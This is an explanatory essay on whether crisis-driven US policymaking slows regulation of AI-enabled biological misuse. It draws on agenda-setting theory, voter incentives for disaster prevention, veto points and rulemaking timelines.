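# Whether crisis-driven policymaking makes the United States slow to regulate AI and biological risks

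## The claim and how American rules are made

No single authority in the United States decides how to regulate a new technology. Congress passes statutes, federal agencies write detailed rules under them, the president instructs the agencies, and the fifty state legislatures pass their own laws. People often complain that this system is crisis-driven because lawmakers don't regulate a technology until it has visibly hurt someone. Biosecurity specialists, who try to keep dangerous organisms out of the wrong hands, now apply this complaint to artificial intelligence (AI). They worry that an AI system could help someone start an epidemic on purpose, and that the government would not act until after a disaster that severe.

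According to *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), a briefing by the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service, no federal statute had created broad powers to regulate AI by July 2026. There was also no overarching biosecurity law with enforceable penalties beyond those of the Federal Select Agent Program, which covers only certain listed pathogens and toxins.

### Who makes the claim, and what they mean by it

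The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which Congress created to advise it, makes an official version of the claim. *Protect Against the Harms of Biotechnology*, part of the commission's final report, calls the government's tools "blunt and reactive". Its main example is AI. OpenAI released ChatGPT in the autumn of 2022, and the government took a year to set up the AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement and standards agency. The commission writes that this "reactive approach lowered confidence" in the government's ability to oversee a powerful technology.

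The example is odd because ChatGPT's release was a product launch and nobody had died, so "reactive" here means something like "caught by surprise". A year is also quick compared with the 13 years the commissioners themselves count for updating federal guidance on screening orders for synthetic genes, and the 10 for modernising oversight of dual-use research of concern (legitimate life-science work whose results someone could readily misuse to cause serious harm).

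*The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology*, from Harvard's Belfer Center, makes a similar complaint, calling governance "fragmented and slow". AI developers' safeguards are mostly voluntary, and screening rules for synthetic DNA do not bind the whole private market. The paper applies the word "reactive" to disease surveillance, which tends to spot an outbreak after it has spread, rather than to lawmaking. It does not attribute slow or fragmented lawmaking to a habit of waiting for disasters.

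*America Needs a Better Playbook for Emergent Technologies* (Forscey, 2024) makes one charge against Congress, that it habitually waits to act. Forscey wrote the paper for the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that was then pressing Congress for mandatory AI safety requirements. Forscey describes a four-step routine. Congress first stands back while companies deploy a product. It then holds hearings on the risks and perhaps introduces a few bills for show. The bills die in committee while members attend to other things. Finally, a catastrophe strikes, and Congress summons the executives to scold them without fixing the underlying problem. Forscey's examples are the Exxon Valdez oil spill, the Equifax data leaks and the Cambridge Analytica scandal over political use of Facebook data.

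This account is gloomier than the usual one, in which a disaster at least produces a law. The Exxon Valdez spill fits the gloomier account badly, since Congress passed an oil-spill statute the following year. If disasters reliably produce rules, waiting means suffering one disaster before a rule is made, but if they lead only to hearings, something other than a lack of disasters is delaying the rules.

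### What AI-enabled biological misuse means

AI-enabled biological misuse is the use of an AI system to help cause deliberate harm with a pathogen or toxin. The term excludes natural outbreaks and laboratory accidents. It covers two kinds of software. A general chatbot can search the literature, explain a protocol and suggest why an experiment failed. The worry is that it could help a malicious person with little training, so the relevant measure is uplift, meaning how much better that person does with the AI than with the other resources they have. A biological design tool is a specialised model, typically trained on data such as DNA or protein sequences, that can predict how biological molecules behave or propose new ones. (The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, uses the broader category "biological tools" in its brief *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), which also includes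 analytical software and parts of automated laboratory workflows.) The worry with design tools is that a capable person could make a pathogen worse than anything in nature. The Belfer Center researchers treat the chatbot problem as more immediate and the design problem as having the highest eventual consequences. The possible controls also differ. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can refuse requests and watch for suspicious use, whereas developers of design tools such as Evo 2 have often released them openly, and a newly designed sequence may get past screening software that looks for known dangerous ones. However, the two kinds of risk are becoming harder to separate. *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (Teran, 2026) reports that general coding agents have lowered the barriers to computational biology, so a novice may increasingly be able to have an agent run the specialised software.

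### Three claims in one

The complaint about crisis-driven policy bundles together three statements that could each be true or false without the others:

1. The American process is reactive: rules mostly follow visible harm.
2. Being reactive is what makes the process slow.
3. For AI-enabled biological misuse, waiting for visible harm is a mistake.

Anticipatory rules, meaning rules that a government adopts before the harm they address has occurred, would count against the first statement. One or two would weaken it only slightly, but a regular pattern of them would weaken it much more, especially in fields that resemble biology or AI. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes American screening of synthetic DNA orders as "a progression of reactive steps", which seems to support the statement. But the history it gives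 begins with the chemical synthesis of poliovirus in 2002, a laboratory demonstration that injured no one. Reacting to a demonstration is much better than reacting to an epidemic, so a fair test has to distinguish the two.

The second statement is about cause, and people assume it more often than they argue for it. If a measure already has attention and support but still takes years, the delay must come from something else, such as a veto point (a stage at which some person or body can stop or delay a measure) or an agency with other priorities. DNA screening looks like such a case. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) finds that bipartisan national-security concern, industry support and actual biosecurity incidents all favor screening, but congressional gridlock and limits of jurisdiction still stand in the way. The National Security Commission on Emerging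 Biotechnology likewise found that many of the responsible agencies see biosecurity as peripheral to their main work. The Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026) calls the system "structurally incapable" of detecting and responding to certain threats, which sounds like a fault of design more than of timing. Bills that sat for years and then cleared the same stages within months of a disaster would support the second statement, because they would suggest that attention was what had been missing.

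Whether waiting is a mistake depends more on the danger itself than on Congress. For many products, waiting is defensible because early harms are small, regulators learn from them, and the eventual rule fits the real problem. The third statement would be weaker if biological misuse were likely to begin with failed or minor attempts that left time to respond, or if early rules were likely to aim at the wrong thing. Some evidence supports the second objection. The Congressional Research Service notes that someone must still synthesise and test an AI-generated design, which may turn out not to be viable and so present no risk. The Belfer researchers, who want much stronger rules, also warn that overreaching ones could slow American medicine and AI. However, the first successful attack might be large and impossible to undo. How likely that is depends partly on how dangerous current models are,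 which no study of American lawmaking can establish.

### Five routes to a rule

"How fast does the United States regulate?" has no single answer, because a rule can arrive by at least five routes.

The first is a statute. Both houses of Congress must pass the same text, and the president must sign it or Congress must override a veto. In an emergency this can take only days, but most bills never become law. A statute can reach everyone in the country and lasts until Congress changes it or a court strikes it down, which is why advocates keep coming back to Congress. *Congress Must Act to Secure U.S. Biotechnology*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that also works on biological threats, says that only legislation can provide a comprehensive and enforceable framework. The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026 would require the Department of Commerce to write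 binding screening rules for companies that sell synthetic DNA, but it stalled in committee, according to the Belfer Center researchers.

As that bill shows, a statute often only allows an agency to start the next route, rulemaking. The Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2026) sets out the default procedure. An agency with authority from Congress publishes a proposed rule and takes public comments, typically for at least 30 days. It reviews the comments, makes any changes it chooses, and publishes a final rule with its responses. The rule generally cannot take effect for another 30 days. If the rule is significant, a White House office reviews both the proposal and the final version, and for the costliest rules it also checks the agency's analysis of costs and benefits.

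The legal minimum is therefore a few months, but USDA's *Rulemaking Process* gives an expected range of one to several years. The resulting rule binds people as a statute does, within the limits of the power Congress granted. It is fairly durable, because an agency must generally repeat the same procedure to repeal it. A court can also throw the rule out, and Congress can overturn it by a fast-track resolution. The law lets an agency move faster, for example in an emergency, by skipping the comment stage where it would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest".

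An executive order, a president's written instruction to federal agencies, is the quickest of the five. The president needs some authority from the Constitution or an existing statute, but does not have to wait for a vote or a comment period. Orders mostly direct the government itself and apply to private companies only where existing law allows. They are also easy to undo. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024) gives the example of what federal contractors must tell employees about unions. George H. W. Bush issued an order on this in 1992, Clinton reversed it in 1993, George W. Bush reversed Clinton's decision in 2001, and Obama reversed Bush's in 2009. President Trump rescinded President Biden's 2023 order on AI in 2025.

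The federal government can also get compliance by attaching conditions to its funding. Congress got states to adopt a minimum drinking age of 21 by withholding some highway money from those that refused. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Funding Conditions* (2026), such conditions work much like a contract. The terms must be clear in advance and related to the purpose of the money, and Congress may not use them to coerce a state. Agencies can set conditions quickly because the comment procedure for ordinary rules does not generally apply to grants. But the conditions bind only those who take the money, and if an agency sets one without clear backing from Congress, a recipient can challenge it in court.

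Federal DNA screening policy currently takes this route. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the version that the White House issued on 5 November 2026. Recipients of federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers who screen their orders, and those who violate the policy can lose up to five years of federal funding. Privately funded laboratories have no such duty. A later administration can revise the policy, as has happened before. The government issued a similar framework in April 2024, and by May 2025 a new executive order had sent it back for revision or replacement, according to ASPR's web page *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*.

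State law is the remaining route, since states can act while Congress is deadlocked. In 2025, California and New York enacted laws that require developers of the largest AI models to publish safety information and report serious incidents. A state law formally applies only to conduct with some connection to the state, but a company that sells nationwide may find it simpler to follow the same practices everywhere.

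Its weak point is preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* traces the doctrine to the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land". A president cannot simply declare state laws void. According to The Regulatory Review's *President Trump Targets State AI Regulations* (2026), the December 2025 executive order against state AI regulation creates a task force to sue states and authorises agencies to withhold federal funds. The order does not itself invalidate any state law, as the law firm Baker Botts notes in *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape*. Congress could invalidate such laws, and a bipartisan House draft would displace state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's June article *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption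 of state laws* (2026).

Faster government action is usually narrower or easier to reverse. A president can sign an order within a week, but a successor can cancel it on the first day in office. A rule that binds the whole market and survives an election tends to take years. Anyone who says the government acted quickly or slowly after an event should specify which route they mean.

### Four dates

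They should also say when they started the clock. Four dates make the comparison possible:

- The first credible warning is the point at which informed people had good reason to expect the harm.
- The triggering event is the incident that moved the measure forward, often what political scientists call a focusing event, a sudden and rare harm that draws everyone's attention at once.
- Adoption is the day the statute, rule, order or policy became final.
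- Entry into force is the day people had to obey it.

An invented case shows how much the choice of starting point matters. In March 1990, engineers publish tests showing that a common household battery can explode while charging. Little happens for thirty years. In March 2020, a battery fire in an apartment building kills forty people. Congress passes a safety law that November, and it takes effect in January 2022. The government adopted the law eight months after the fire and had it in force in under two years, which is respectable. But people waited almost thirty-two years after the warning for protection, and thirty of those years passed before the fire. A defender of the system and a critic could each cite a correct figure.

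The dates alone do not explain the gap. Perhaps nobody in Congress thought about batteries until the fire, which would support the idea that a reactive process is slow. Or perhaps a sponsor introduced a bill every two years and one committee chair blocked it each time. In that case the issue already had attention and a veto point caused the delay, although the fire may still have finally persuaded the chair to relent. Telling the two explanations apart requires looking at what people tried to do between the warning and the event. An anticipatory rule is adopted before the harm has happened, so its delay runs from the warning to adoption.

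The date of the warning is the least certain of the four. People remember the warnings that came true, but for every engineer who was right about batteries, several may have been wrong about something else. A government that acted on every warning would have written many useless rules. A warning therefore counts as credible only if informed people had good reason to believe it at the time, such as a published experiment, an official finding or a near miss. Even then, reasonable people will sometimes choose dates years apart.

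## Why visible harm gets attention and prevention gets little reward

In the battery example, thirty years passed between the engineers' tests and the fire. Political scientists have a fairly well-developed explanation for such gaps. Officials never have enough attention for every problem, and preventing a disaster may not win them any votes.

### Kingdon's policy window

Most later work builds on that of John Kingdon, a political scientist who interviewed people in and around the federal government in the late 1970s about what they were working on and why. Kingdon concluded that policymaking rarely moves in order from a problem to a solution to a vote. Three processes, which he called streams, run at the same time and mostly independently.

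In the problem stream, people come to see a condition as a problem that government should deal with, such as when a statistic gets worse or a bridge falls down. In the policy stream, specialists in agencies, universities and pressure groups draft proposals and argue over them, often for years before anyone in power asks for one. The politics stream consists of elections, the public mood, and changes in who runs the White House and congressional committees.

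A policy window is a short period in which a recognised problem, a ready proposal and political support coincide, so that a change can pass. Someone still has to connect the three, and Kingdon called the people who do this policy entrepreneurs. They have typically been pushing a proposal for years, and when a suitable problem arises they present the proposal as the solution. They have to act quickly, because attention soon moves elsewhere or the key supporter loses an election.

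*Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) gives an example from California. In January 2005, experts called the flood risk in the state's Central Valley a "ticking time bomb," but little happened. Hurricane Katrina then flooded New Orleans. In 2006, after a ballot argument that cited Katrina, Californians approved $4.1 billion in bonds for flood control. The measure won 67% of the vote even in Los Angeles County, although most of the money would be spent elsewhere. California's levees were no more dangerous than before Katrina, but voters had since seen a flood disaster on television.

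Kingdon argues that a disaster is only one way to open a policy window. A new president or a law about to expire can also open one. A disaster can also fail to produce new policy if nobody has a workable proposal ready, which may be why some catastrophes lead only to the angry hearings that Forscey describes. The stalled bill on DNA synthesis screening is in a better position because its supporters have already written the text.

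### Which disasters become focusing events

Thomas Birkland, who studied disasters, defines a focusing event as a sudden, fairly rare event that does harm or reveals that greater harm is possible. The harm is concentrated on an identifiable place or group, and the public and policymakers learn of the event at about the same time.

This last condition matters because when a problem builds slowly, as with a rising rate of some disease, officials and companies usually see the figures first and have time to decide how to present them. They get no such head start on an oil spill. For a few weeks afterward, groups that normally lose the argument can point to something everyone has just seen.

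Birkland's *After Disaster* compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. His lecture slides on the book, hosted by MIT OpenCourseWare, set out a "political model" in which the attention a disaster gets depends on damage and deaths, but also on media coverage, the scope of the disaster, how many people mobilise to talk about the issue, and their attitude to existing policy.

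The model fitted earthquakes better than hurricanes. Birkland argues that this is because earthquakes involve more politics, citing testimony to Congress. At earthquake hearings that weren't about a specific event, the main topic was the National Earthquake Hazards Reduction Program, a federal effort to understand earthquakes and limit the damage they do. At hurricane hearings, the main topic was disaster relief, whether or not a storm had just struck. Seismologists and engineers had a programme to defend and improve, while no equally organised group of experts was pressing Congress to prevent hurricane damage.

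When an earthquake hearing concerned a specific earthquake, the main topic was relief. Experts had the chance to discuss reducing the hazard mainly when there had been no recent earthquake. This complicates the expectation that disasters lead to prevention.

Oil spills differ from both because they have an obvious culprit. Environmental groups already oppose the companies involved, and a spill gives them pictures and a company to blame. Nobody can campaign against a hurricane in the same way. Nuclear accidents also set organised opponents against an organised industry, but the United States has had only one very prominent accident at a commercial reactor, at Three Mile Island in 1979. One accident is weak evidence of how nuclear accidents in general affect the agenda.

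Biosecurity looks more like earthquakes than hurricanes in that specialists have spent years preparing proposals. It is less clear whether many other people would organise to support them.

### Long stability and sudden jumps

Kingdon and Birkland explain how a particular issue gets policymakers' attention. In 1993, Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones proposed a more general theory called punctuated equilibrium, named after an idea in evolutionary biology. They argued that a policy typically changes very little for years and then changes a great deal at once.

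They give two reasons, limited attention and institutional resistance. Officials watch a few familiar indicators and neglect the rest, so when they finally notice that the world has changed, they have a lot of catching up to do. Even then, people who want to act must win agreement from many others who can refuse (the veto points of the American system). Pressure too weak to overcome this resistance achieves almost nothing. Once the pressure is strong enough, those who have assembled a majority have little reason to settle for a small adjustment.

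*Policy Punctuations in American Political Institutions* (Jones, Sulkin and Larsen, 2003) begins with an example that involves no disaster. Congress amended Social Security, the federal pension system, in 1939 and then made only two very minor adjustments in the next decade, even though the issue received plenty of attention for much of that time. Presidents Roosevelt and Truman both urged reform, committees in both houses held hearings and approved legislation, and members introduced 54 bills in 1941 alone. Attention fluctuated, and members introduced only 17 bills in 1943, when other matters had pushed the issue aside. Then in 1950 Congress raised benefits by 77% and greatly extended coverage.

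One example doesn't establish a general pattern, so Jones and his coauthors collected thousands of year-to-year changes and looked at their distribution. If governments adjusted smoothly to many independent pieces of information, the changes should roughly follow a bell curve. If the theory is right, there should be more tiny and enormous changes than a bell curve predicts, and fewer in between.

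The usual measure of this is kurtosis. To calculate it, take each change's distance from the average change, raise it to the fourth power, and average the results. Then divide by the square of the average squared distance:

$$k = \frac{\text{average of } (x-\mu)^4}{\left(\text{average of } (x-\mu)^2\right)^2}$$

Here $x$ is a change and $\mu$ is the average change. The fourth power gives extreme values far more weight, and the division removes the effect of the data's overall spread. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3.

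Suppose two governments each run 32 programmes. In the first, half the budgets rise by 5% and half fall by 5%. In the second, 30 budgets stay the same, one rises by 20% and one falls by 20%. Both governments have an average change of zero and an average squared change of 25, so the usual measure of spread is the same for both. But the average fourth power of the changes is 625 in the first government and 10,000 in the second. Dividing each by 625, the square of 25, gives a kurtosis of 1 for the first and 16 for the second.

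Real American data look much more like the second government. These are some of the values that Jones and his coauthors calculated:

| What changes | Kurtosis |
|---|---|
| Votes in US House elections | 3.7 |
| Dow Jones stock index | 7.6 |
| Presidential executive orders | 9.8 |
| *New York Times* stories by topic | 10.2 |
| Federal statutes by topic | 23.8 |
| House hearings by topic | 29.3 |
| Federal budget outlays | 59.6 |
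| Congressional budget authority | 85.3 |

Every value is above 3. Elections, markets and news coverage average about 6, lawmaking activities about 23, and budgets about 72. Jones and colleagues read this as evidence that decisions become jumpier as they become harder to make. News coverage is also jumpy, even though it requires hardly anyone's agreement, which suggests that attention alone produces some of the effect.

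The fit is good but not perfect. Hearings should be easier to arrange than statutes are to pass, yet their kurtosis is slightly higher. Executive orders had far lower kurtosis than the researchers expected, which makes some sense because a president can sign one without a majority in Congress. A few extreme cases can dominate kurtosis, so the researchers excluded changes above 1,000%. They also fitted whole probability curves to the data instead of relying on kurtosis alone.

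A more basic limitation is that kurtosis doesn't show why a jump happened. A tenfold increase in a budget line counts the same whether it followed a flood, an election or a report about future risks. The budget data therefore support the idea that policy moves in jumps, but they don't show how many of the jumps were reactions to harm.

### What voters reward

Attention explains why officials might overlook a danger. When they do know about one, whether they act depends partly on how much they expect acting to help them at the next election.

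Healy and Malhotra tested this with natural disasters, which are useful because nobody chooses when they occur. They collected data on presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 in nearly all of the 3,141 American counties. For each county, they measured the damage from natural disasters in the three years before an election and two kinds of federal spending, relief and preparedness. Relief spending consists of payments made after a disaster, such as compensation to farmers for lost crops, while preparedness spending funds earlier work such as flood control and emergency planning.

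They then asked whether the president's party did better where it had spent more. They compared each county with itself at other elections, because counties differ in many ways besides the disasters they suffer. They also adjusted for nationwide shifts in each election year, and for the party's previous vote in the county, because presidents sent more relief to counties that already supported them.

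Voters rewarded the president's party for relief spending. An increase from $1 to $10 per person was associated with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000. The estimated effect of preparedness spending was close to zero and slightly negative. The reward for relief came entirely from payments to individuals. Relief money that went to local governments, for work such as clearing debris, had no detectable effect on the vote.

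Government spending roughly matched these incentives. Between 1985 and 2004, the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on disaster relief and $195 million a year on preparedness, in 2008 dollars.

The low reward for preparedness is a problem because preparedness works. Healy and Malhotra estimate that a dollar of it prevented about $15 of later damage. They found that counties that had received 1% more preparedness money over the previous two election cycles suffered about 0.105% less damage in the current one. Damage nationwide averaged $47 billion per cycle, defined as the three years before an election, so a 0.105% reduction is worth $49.4 million. One per cent of preparedness spending was only $6.7 million, so each dollar avoided $7.37 of damage within a single cycle. Because flood walls last longer than one cycle, the researchers also counted the benefits in later cycles,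 allowing for 6% annual wear and a 4% interest rate, which raised the total to about $15.

The estimated $15 return per dollar is imprecise, though people often quote it as exact. The paper's margin of error, taken at face value, gives a 95% range of roughly $3 to $27. The figure is also an average over the projects that the government chose to fund. If it funded the best ones first, the next dollar would achieve less, as Healy and Malhotra point out. Still, even the bottom of the range is a good return. The estimate covers floods and storms, and it should not be applied to biosecurity, where there is no comparable record of damage on which to base an estimate.

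Healy and Malhotra called voters myopic and wrote that they "seem interested only in the cure", but their tests give little support to the idea that voters have short memories or are impatient. Spending in the year before an election had about the same effect on votes as spending over three years. Preparedness projects that began and finished within one presidential term won no more votes than longer ones.

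A simpler explanation is that voters never heard about the preparedness money. *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) argues that earlier researchers inferred what voters want from election results without asking them. In its 2021 survey of 2,932 American adults, 69% said the government should prioritise prevention and 20% chose relief. Prevention also had majority support among Trump voters and among people with little trust in government. Giving respondents arguments for the other side hardly narrowed the preference for prevention.

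They also described a hypothetical governor seeking re-election and varied what the governor had spent on disasters. Respondents rewarded prevention more than relief, the opposite of what Healy and Malhotra found in real elections.

Prevention is easy to favour in a survey, where the question supplies the facts and nobody is attacking the governor for wasting money. The respondents were also not a random sample of Americans. But Gilens and colleagues also have some evidence from actual votes, in which state ballot measures on disaster prevention passed about as often as other measures. However, a ballot tells voters about a proposal they might otherwise not have heard of.

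If ignorance is the main problem, publicity should help, and tentative evidence suggests that it does. In the late 1990s, the Federal Emergency Management Agency gave grants to 57 communities under Project Impact, a preparedness program that deliberately involved local businesses and leaders. Between the 1996 and 2000 elections, the change in vote share for the president's party was 1.9 percentage points more favorable in the counties with these communities than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra consider this only suggestive because the counties may have differed in other ways.

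It may not matter much to a politician whether voters fail to notice prevention or don't care about it, since it wins no more votes in one case than in the other. The difference matters a good deal to someone trying to change the incentive, because informing people is easier than changing what they want. An easy first step would be to correct legislators' beliefs about what voters want. Gilens and colleagues cite research in which state legislators wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief than prevention.

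### An official's choice

Voters might know that prevention is underfunded, want more of it, and still re-elect the politicians who underfund it. Gailmard and Patty (2019), in *Preventing Prevention*, built a mathematical model in which rational voters behave this way. The key assumption is that politicians know their own motives and voters don't. Prevention costs money now and its benefits come later, so at election time voters see the spending and have to guess the motive behind it.

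An invented example shows how this can happen. A governor must choose between a small levee programme and a large one, and the state's engineers have privately advised that the large one is worth the money. Nine in ten politicians are honest, and the rest would use a large programme to steer contracts to friends. Suppose voters expect 5% of honest governors and 90% of crooked ones to choose the large programme.

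In an example with 1,000 governors, 900 are honest and 100 are crooked. Of these, 45 honest governors and 90 crooked ones choose the large programme, so two-thirds of the governors with large programmes are crooked. A voter who sees a large programme does better to elect the challenger, who has a one in ten chance of being crooked. About 1% of the governors with small programmes are crooked, so voters sensibly keep them.

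Suppose an honest governor values re-election at 100 points and the extra protection from the large levee programme at 40. The small programme gives her a 95% chance of re-election, worth 95 points. The large one gives her a 20% chance, worth 20 points, plus 40 for the extra protection, for a total of 60. She therefore chooses the small programme. Nearly every other honest governor reasons the same way, while corrupt governors still choose the large one because they collect their share before the election. Voters' suspicion of large programmes therefore remains justified.

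Nobody in this example is short-sighted or misinformed about the danger. Voters can work out that honest governors are building too little, but they have no safe way to reward one who builds more. After a flood, this problem largely disappears, because voters can see the ruined houses and don't need to wonder why the governor is sending money.

The survey by Gilens and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that voters are strongly suspicious of prevention spending in practice. Respondents did not find the risk of misspent funds an especially persuasive reason to prefer relief. They also rewarded the hypothetical governor who spent more on prevention, whereas voters in Gailmard and Patty's model would have punished that governor. However, the survey described the spending as prevention, while voters in the model cannot be sure that it is.

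Politicians may have even less incentive to pass safety rules than to build levees. A levee employs people, and voters can see it. A rule that requires companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA costs identifiable firms money, and voters have nothing to see if it works. This is an inference from Healy and Malhotra's results, because nobody has run their test on regulation.

### How well the theories hold up

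All of this makes crisis-driven policy sound almost inevitable, and the theories have some weaknesses that should temper that impression.

One problem with this research is hindsight. If researchers call an event "focusing" because Congress acted after it, then the claim that focusing events lead to action is true by definition. Policy windows have the same problem, because the clearest sign that a window was open is that a policy passed. Researchers can avoid this by selecting events by their physical features, such as deaths and damage, before checking which ones changed anything. Scholars who take this approach call these "potential focusing events", and they also have to count disasters that have since been forgotten.

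In Healy and Malhotra's data, 95% of counties had at least one disaster causing $50,000 or more in damage in the three years before any given election. Relief spending rose where damage was higher, but preparedness spending did not rise by a statistically detectable amount. Katrina seems to have been exceptional in drawing public interest to prevention, and even that interest didn't last. In late 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents named repairing the levees and pumps as one of the top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of the city's voters named flood protection as the top concern. The two questions differ, so the real decline was probably smaller than it looks, but it was surely large.

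The American government sometimes acts after disasters, but usually it doesn't. Birkland and Schwaeble (2019), in *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process*, stress that focusing events work differently at different times and in different policy areas. Covid-19 fits the concept only loosely. The pandemic killed more than a million Americans, but it unfolded over months and years, and Birkland defines focusing events as sudden. An epidemic started deliberately could begin just as slowly.

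The theories also can't predict which year a policy window will open, though they can explain why an issue is more likely to advance after certain events. Jones and colleagues compare policy change to earthquakes. Geologists know the general pattern of large and small shocks but can't predict the next one.

There is fairly clear evidence that other democracies also lurch from neglect to overhaul. Baumgartner and colleagues (2009) compared the United States with Belgium and Denmark using kurtosis, which is high when most policy changes are tiny and a few are huge. It was high in all three countries, and it rose as decisions became harder to reach. Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues found the same pattern in the budgets of a group of Western democracies, under both presidents and prime ministers, in *A General Empirical Law of Public Budgets* (2009).

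They also argued that budget changes follow a power law, a curve on which extreme events are much more common than under a bell curve. That claim is less certain. Researchers often identify a power law by plotting the data on logarithmic scales and looking for a straight line, but Fatke, Breunig and Jones (2020) warn in *How to Assess Power Law Behavior Using Stochastic Process Methods* that such plots can mislead. Jones co-wrote both papers. The warning concerns the exact shape of the curve, so budgets can still move in jumps even if they don't follow a power law.

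All governments have limited attention, and politicians in other countries also have to face voters. The United States may still stand out in how hard it is to pass a law once people are paying attention. The 2009 budget study found that differences between countries roughly matched differences in institutional resistance, but budgets are an indirect guide to regulation. A country could have budgets that change suddenly and still regulate chemicals promptly, or the reverse. Showing that the United States makes safety rules more slowly than other democracies would require comparing how long each country took to act on the same danger, and how long each stage took.

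## Where a rule is delayed

Suppose a year has passed since the engineers in the battery example published their tests, and nobody has died yet. A senator introduces a bill that would make manufacturers test household batteries before selling them and leave the details to a federal department. Many people, one after another, can stop or delay the measure before any company has to test anything.

### From a bill to an enforceable rule

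The Senate sends the bill to the committee that handles consumer products. A matching bill in the House may go to two or three committees whose subjects overlap. Each committee's chair decides whether to hold a hearing and a vote, so a chair who dislikes the bill can block it by doing nothing. When the two-year Congress ends, the bill dies and its sponsor has to start again.

If the committees approve the bill, it still needs time on the floor. Party leaders control the schedule, and a battery bill competes with budgets, nominations and whatever is in the news. The Senate usually passes minor bills by unanimous consent, which takes a few minutes, but if one senator objects, a bill can take several days. Leaders seldom spend that long on a bill that few voters have heard of. Opponents can also filibuster, which means refusing to let debate end, and it takes 60 of the 100 senators to overrule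 them. Once both houses agree on one text, the president may veto it, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house.

Even if all of that goes well, the head of the department can still put the battery standard at the bottom of the list. Once work begins, staff have to find out how batteries fail and what testing would cost. A significant rule then goes through White House review twice, before and after the public comments on it. A review typically takes about two and a half months, according to CEI's *A note on rule reviews at OMB*, though the Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification* mentions a worker-safety rule that spent three years under review.

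Congress can overturn the final rule, or manufacturers can sue and ask a judge to suspend it while the case continues. If the rule takes effect, Congress can still refuse to pay for inspectors. A later administration can also repeal it, sometimes without the full procedure. In April 2025 the president directed agencies by memorandum to skip the comment stage for certain repeals where the law allows it, according to *Federal Rulemaking* (2026), a review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress.

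### Why a majority is not enough

Krehbiel argues in *Pivotal Politics* that the deciding vote on a bill is the one that ends a filibuster or overrides a veto, not the one that gives the bill a majority. This is why Congress can deadlock even when one party controls both houses and the presidency.

In an invented example, the strictness of battery law runs from 0 to 10, and current law is at 2. When senators are ranked from the strictest to the most lenient, the first 51 want at least 6, the 60th wants 3, and the 67th wants 2. Each senator prefers whichever option is closer to what she wants.

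A bill at 6 has a majority, but the 60th senator prefers 3. The current law is one step from her position and the bill is three steps away, so she would rather keep the law. She will support a filibuster against anything stricter than 4, so supporters can get only a weak bill even with a friendly president. If the president is hostile, they need the 67th senator to override the veto. That senator is happy with the current law, so nothing passes.

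Now suppose the president is friendly and the fire moves the 60th senator from 3 to 5. She will then accept anything up to 8, so the bill at 6 passes. Reporters would accurately say that Congress acted only after forty people died. But the bill needed the fire because of the 60-vote rule. If the Senate decided by simple majority, the same bill could have passed years earlier.

Such a deadlock can also end without a disaster. Brady and Volden, in *Revolving Gridlock* (1998), describe how the federal minimum wage stayed at $3.35 an hour for most of the 1980s because enough legislators could block a change in either direction. In September 1988, 53 senators voted to end a filibuster against an increase, seven short of the number needed. Inflation kept reducing what $3.35 could buy, and by 1989 the wage was so far below what most of Congress wanted that the deadlock ended, under a Republican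 president. New technology could have a similar effect on a safety law, because an unchanged law may cover less and less of the danger.

The evidence for Krehbiel's theory is mixed. The theory predicts fewer major laws when the pivotal legislators are further apart, but Gray and Jenkins (2017), in *Pivotal Politics and the ideological content of Landmark Laws*, acknowledge that earlier tests gave this little support. The prediction held when they counted only laws that divide people by ideology, but the relationship was reversed for other laws. Hopkins found support in both parties for screening DNA orders, so a screening bill may not be very ideological. If it isn't, the 60-vote rule is a poor explanation for its delay, and committee chairs and crowded schedules are more likely ones.

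*Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis, 2000) applies similar reasoning to any political system. A veto player is a person or body whose agreement is needed to change existing policy. For ordinary legislation, Greece's constitution creates one veto player (the parliament), and the US Constitution creates three (the House, the Senate and the president). Policy becomes harder to change when there are more veto players or their views are further apart, but adding a player whose views lie between those of the others makes no difference.

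One of Tsebelis's examples involves no disaster. European governments had long made most joint decisions unanimously, so each had a veto. In 1987 they adopted qualified majority voting on many matters, and within five years they completed the single market through hundreds of pieces of legislation. Removing vetoes seems to have helped a great deal, though the governments presumably accepted the new voting rule partly because they already wanted the market.

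### How long rulemaking takes

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which writes workplace safety rules, is the usual example of a slow agency. GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) timed the 58 significant standards that OSHA finished between 1981 and 2010. The standards took an average of seven years and nine months from the first public sign of work to the final rule. The slowest, on construction scaffolds, took 19 years. The fastest, which set exposure limits for hundreds of air contaminants at once, took 15 months, but a court later threw it out.

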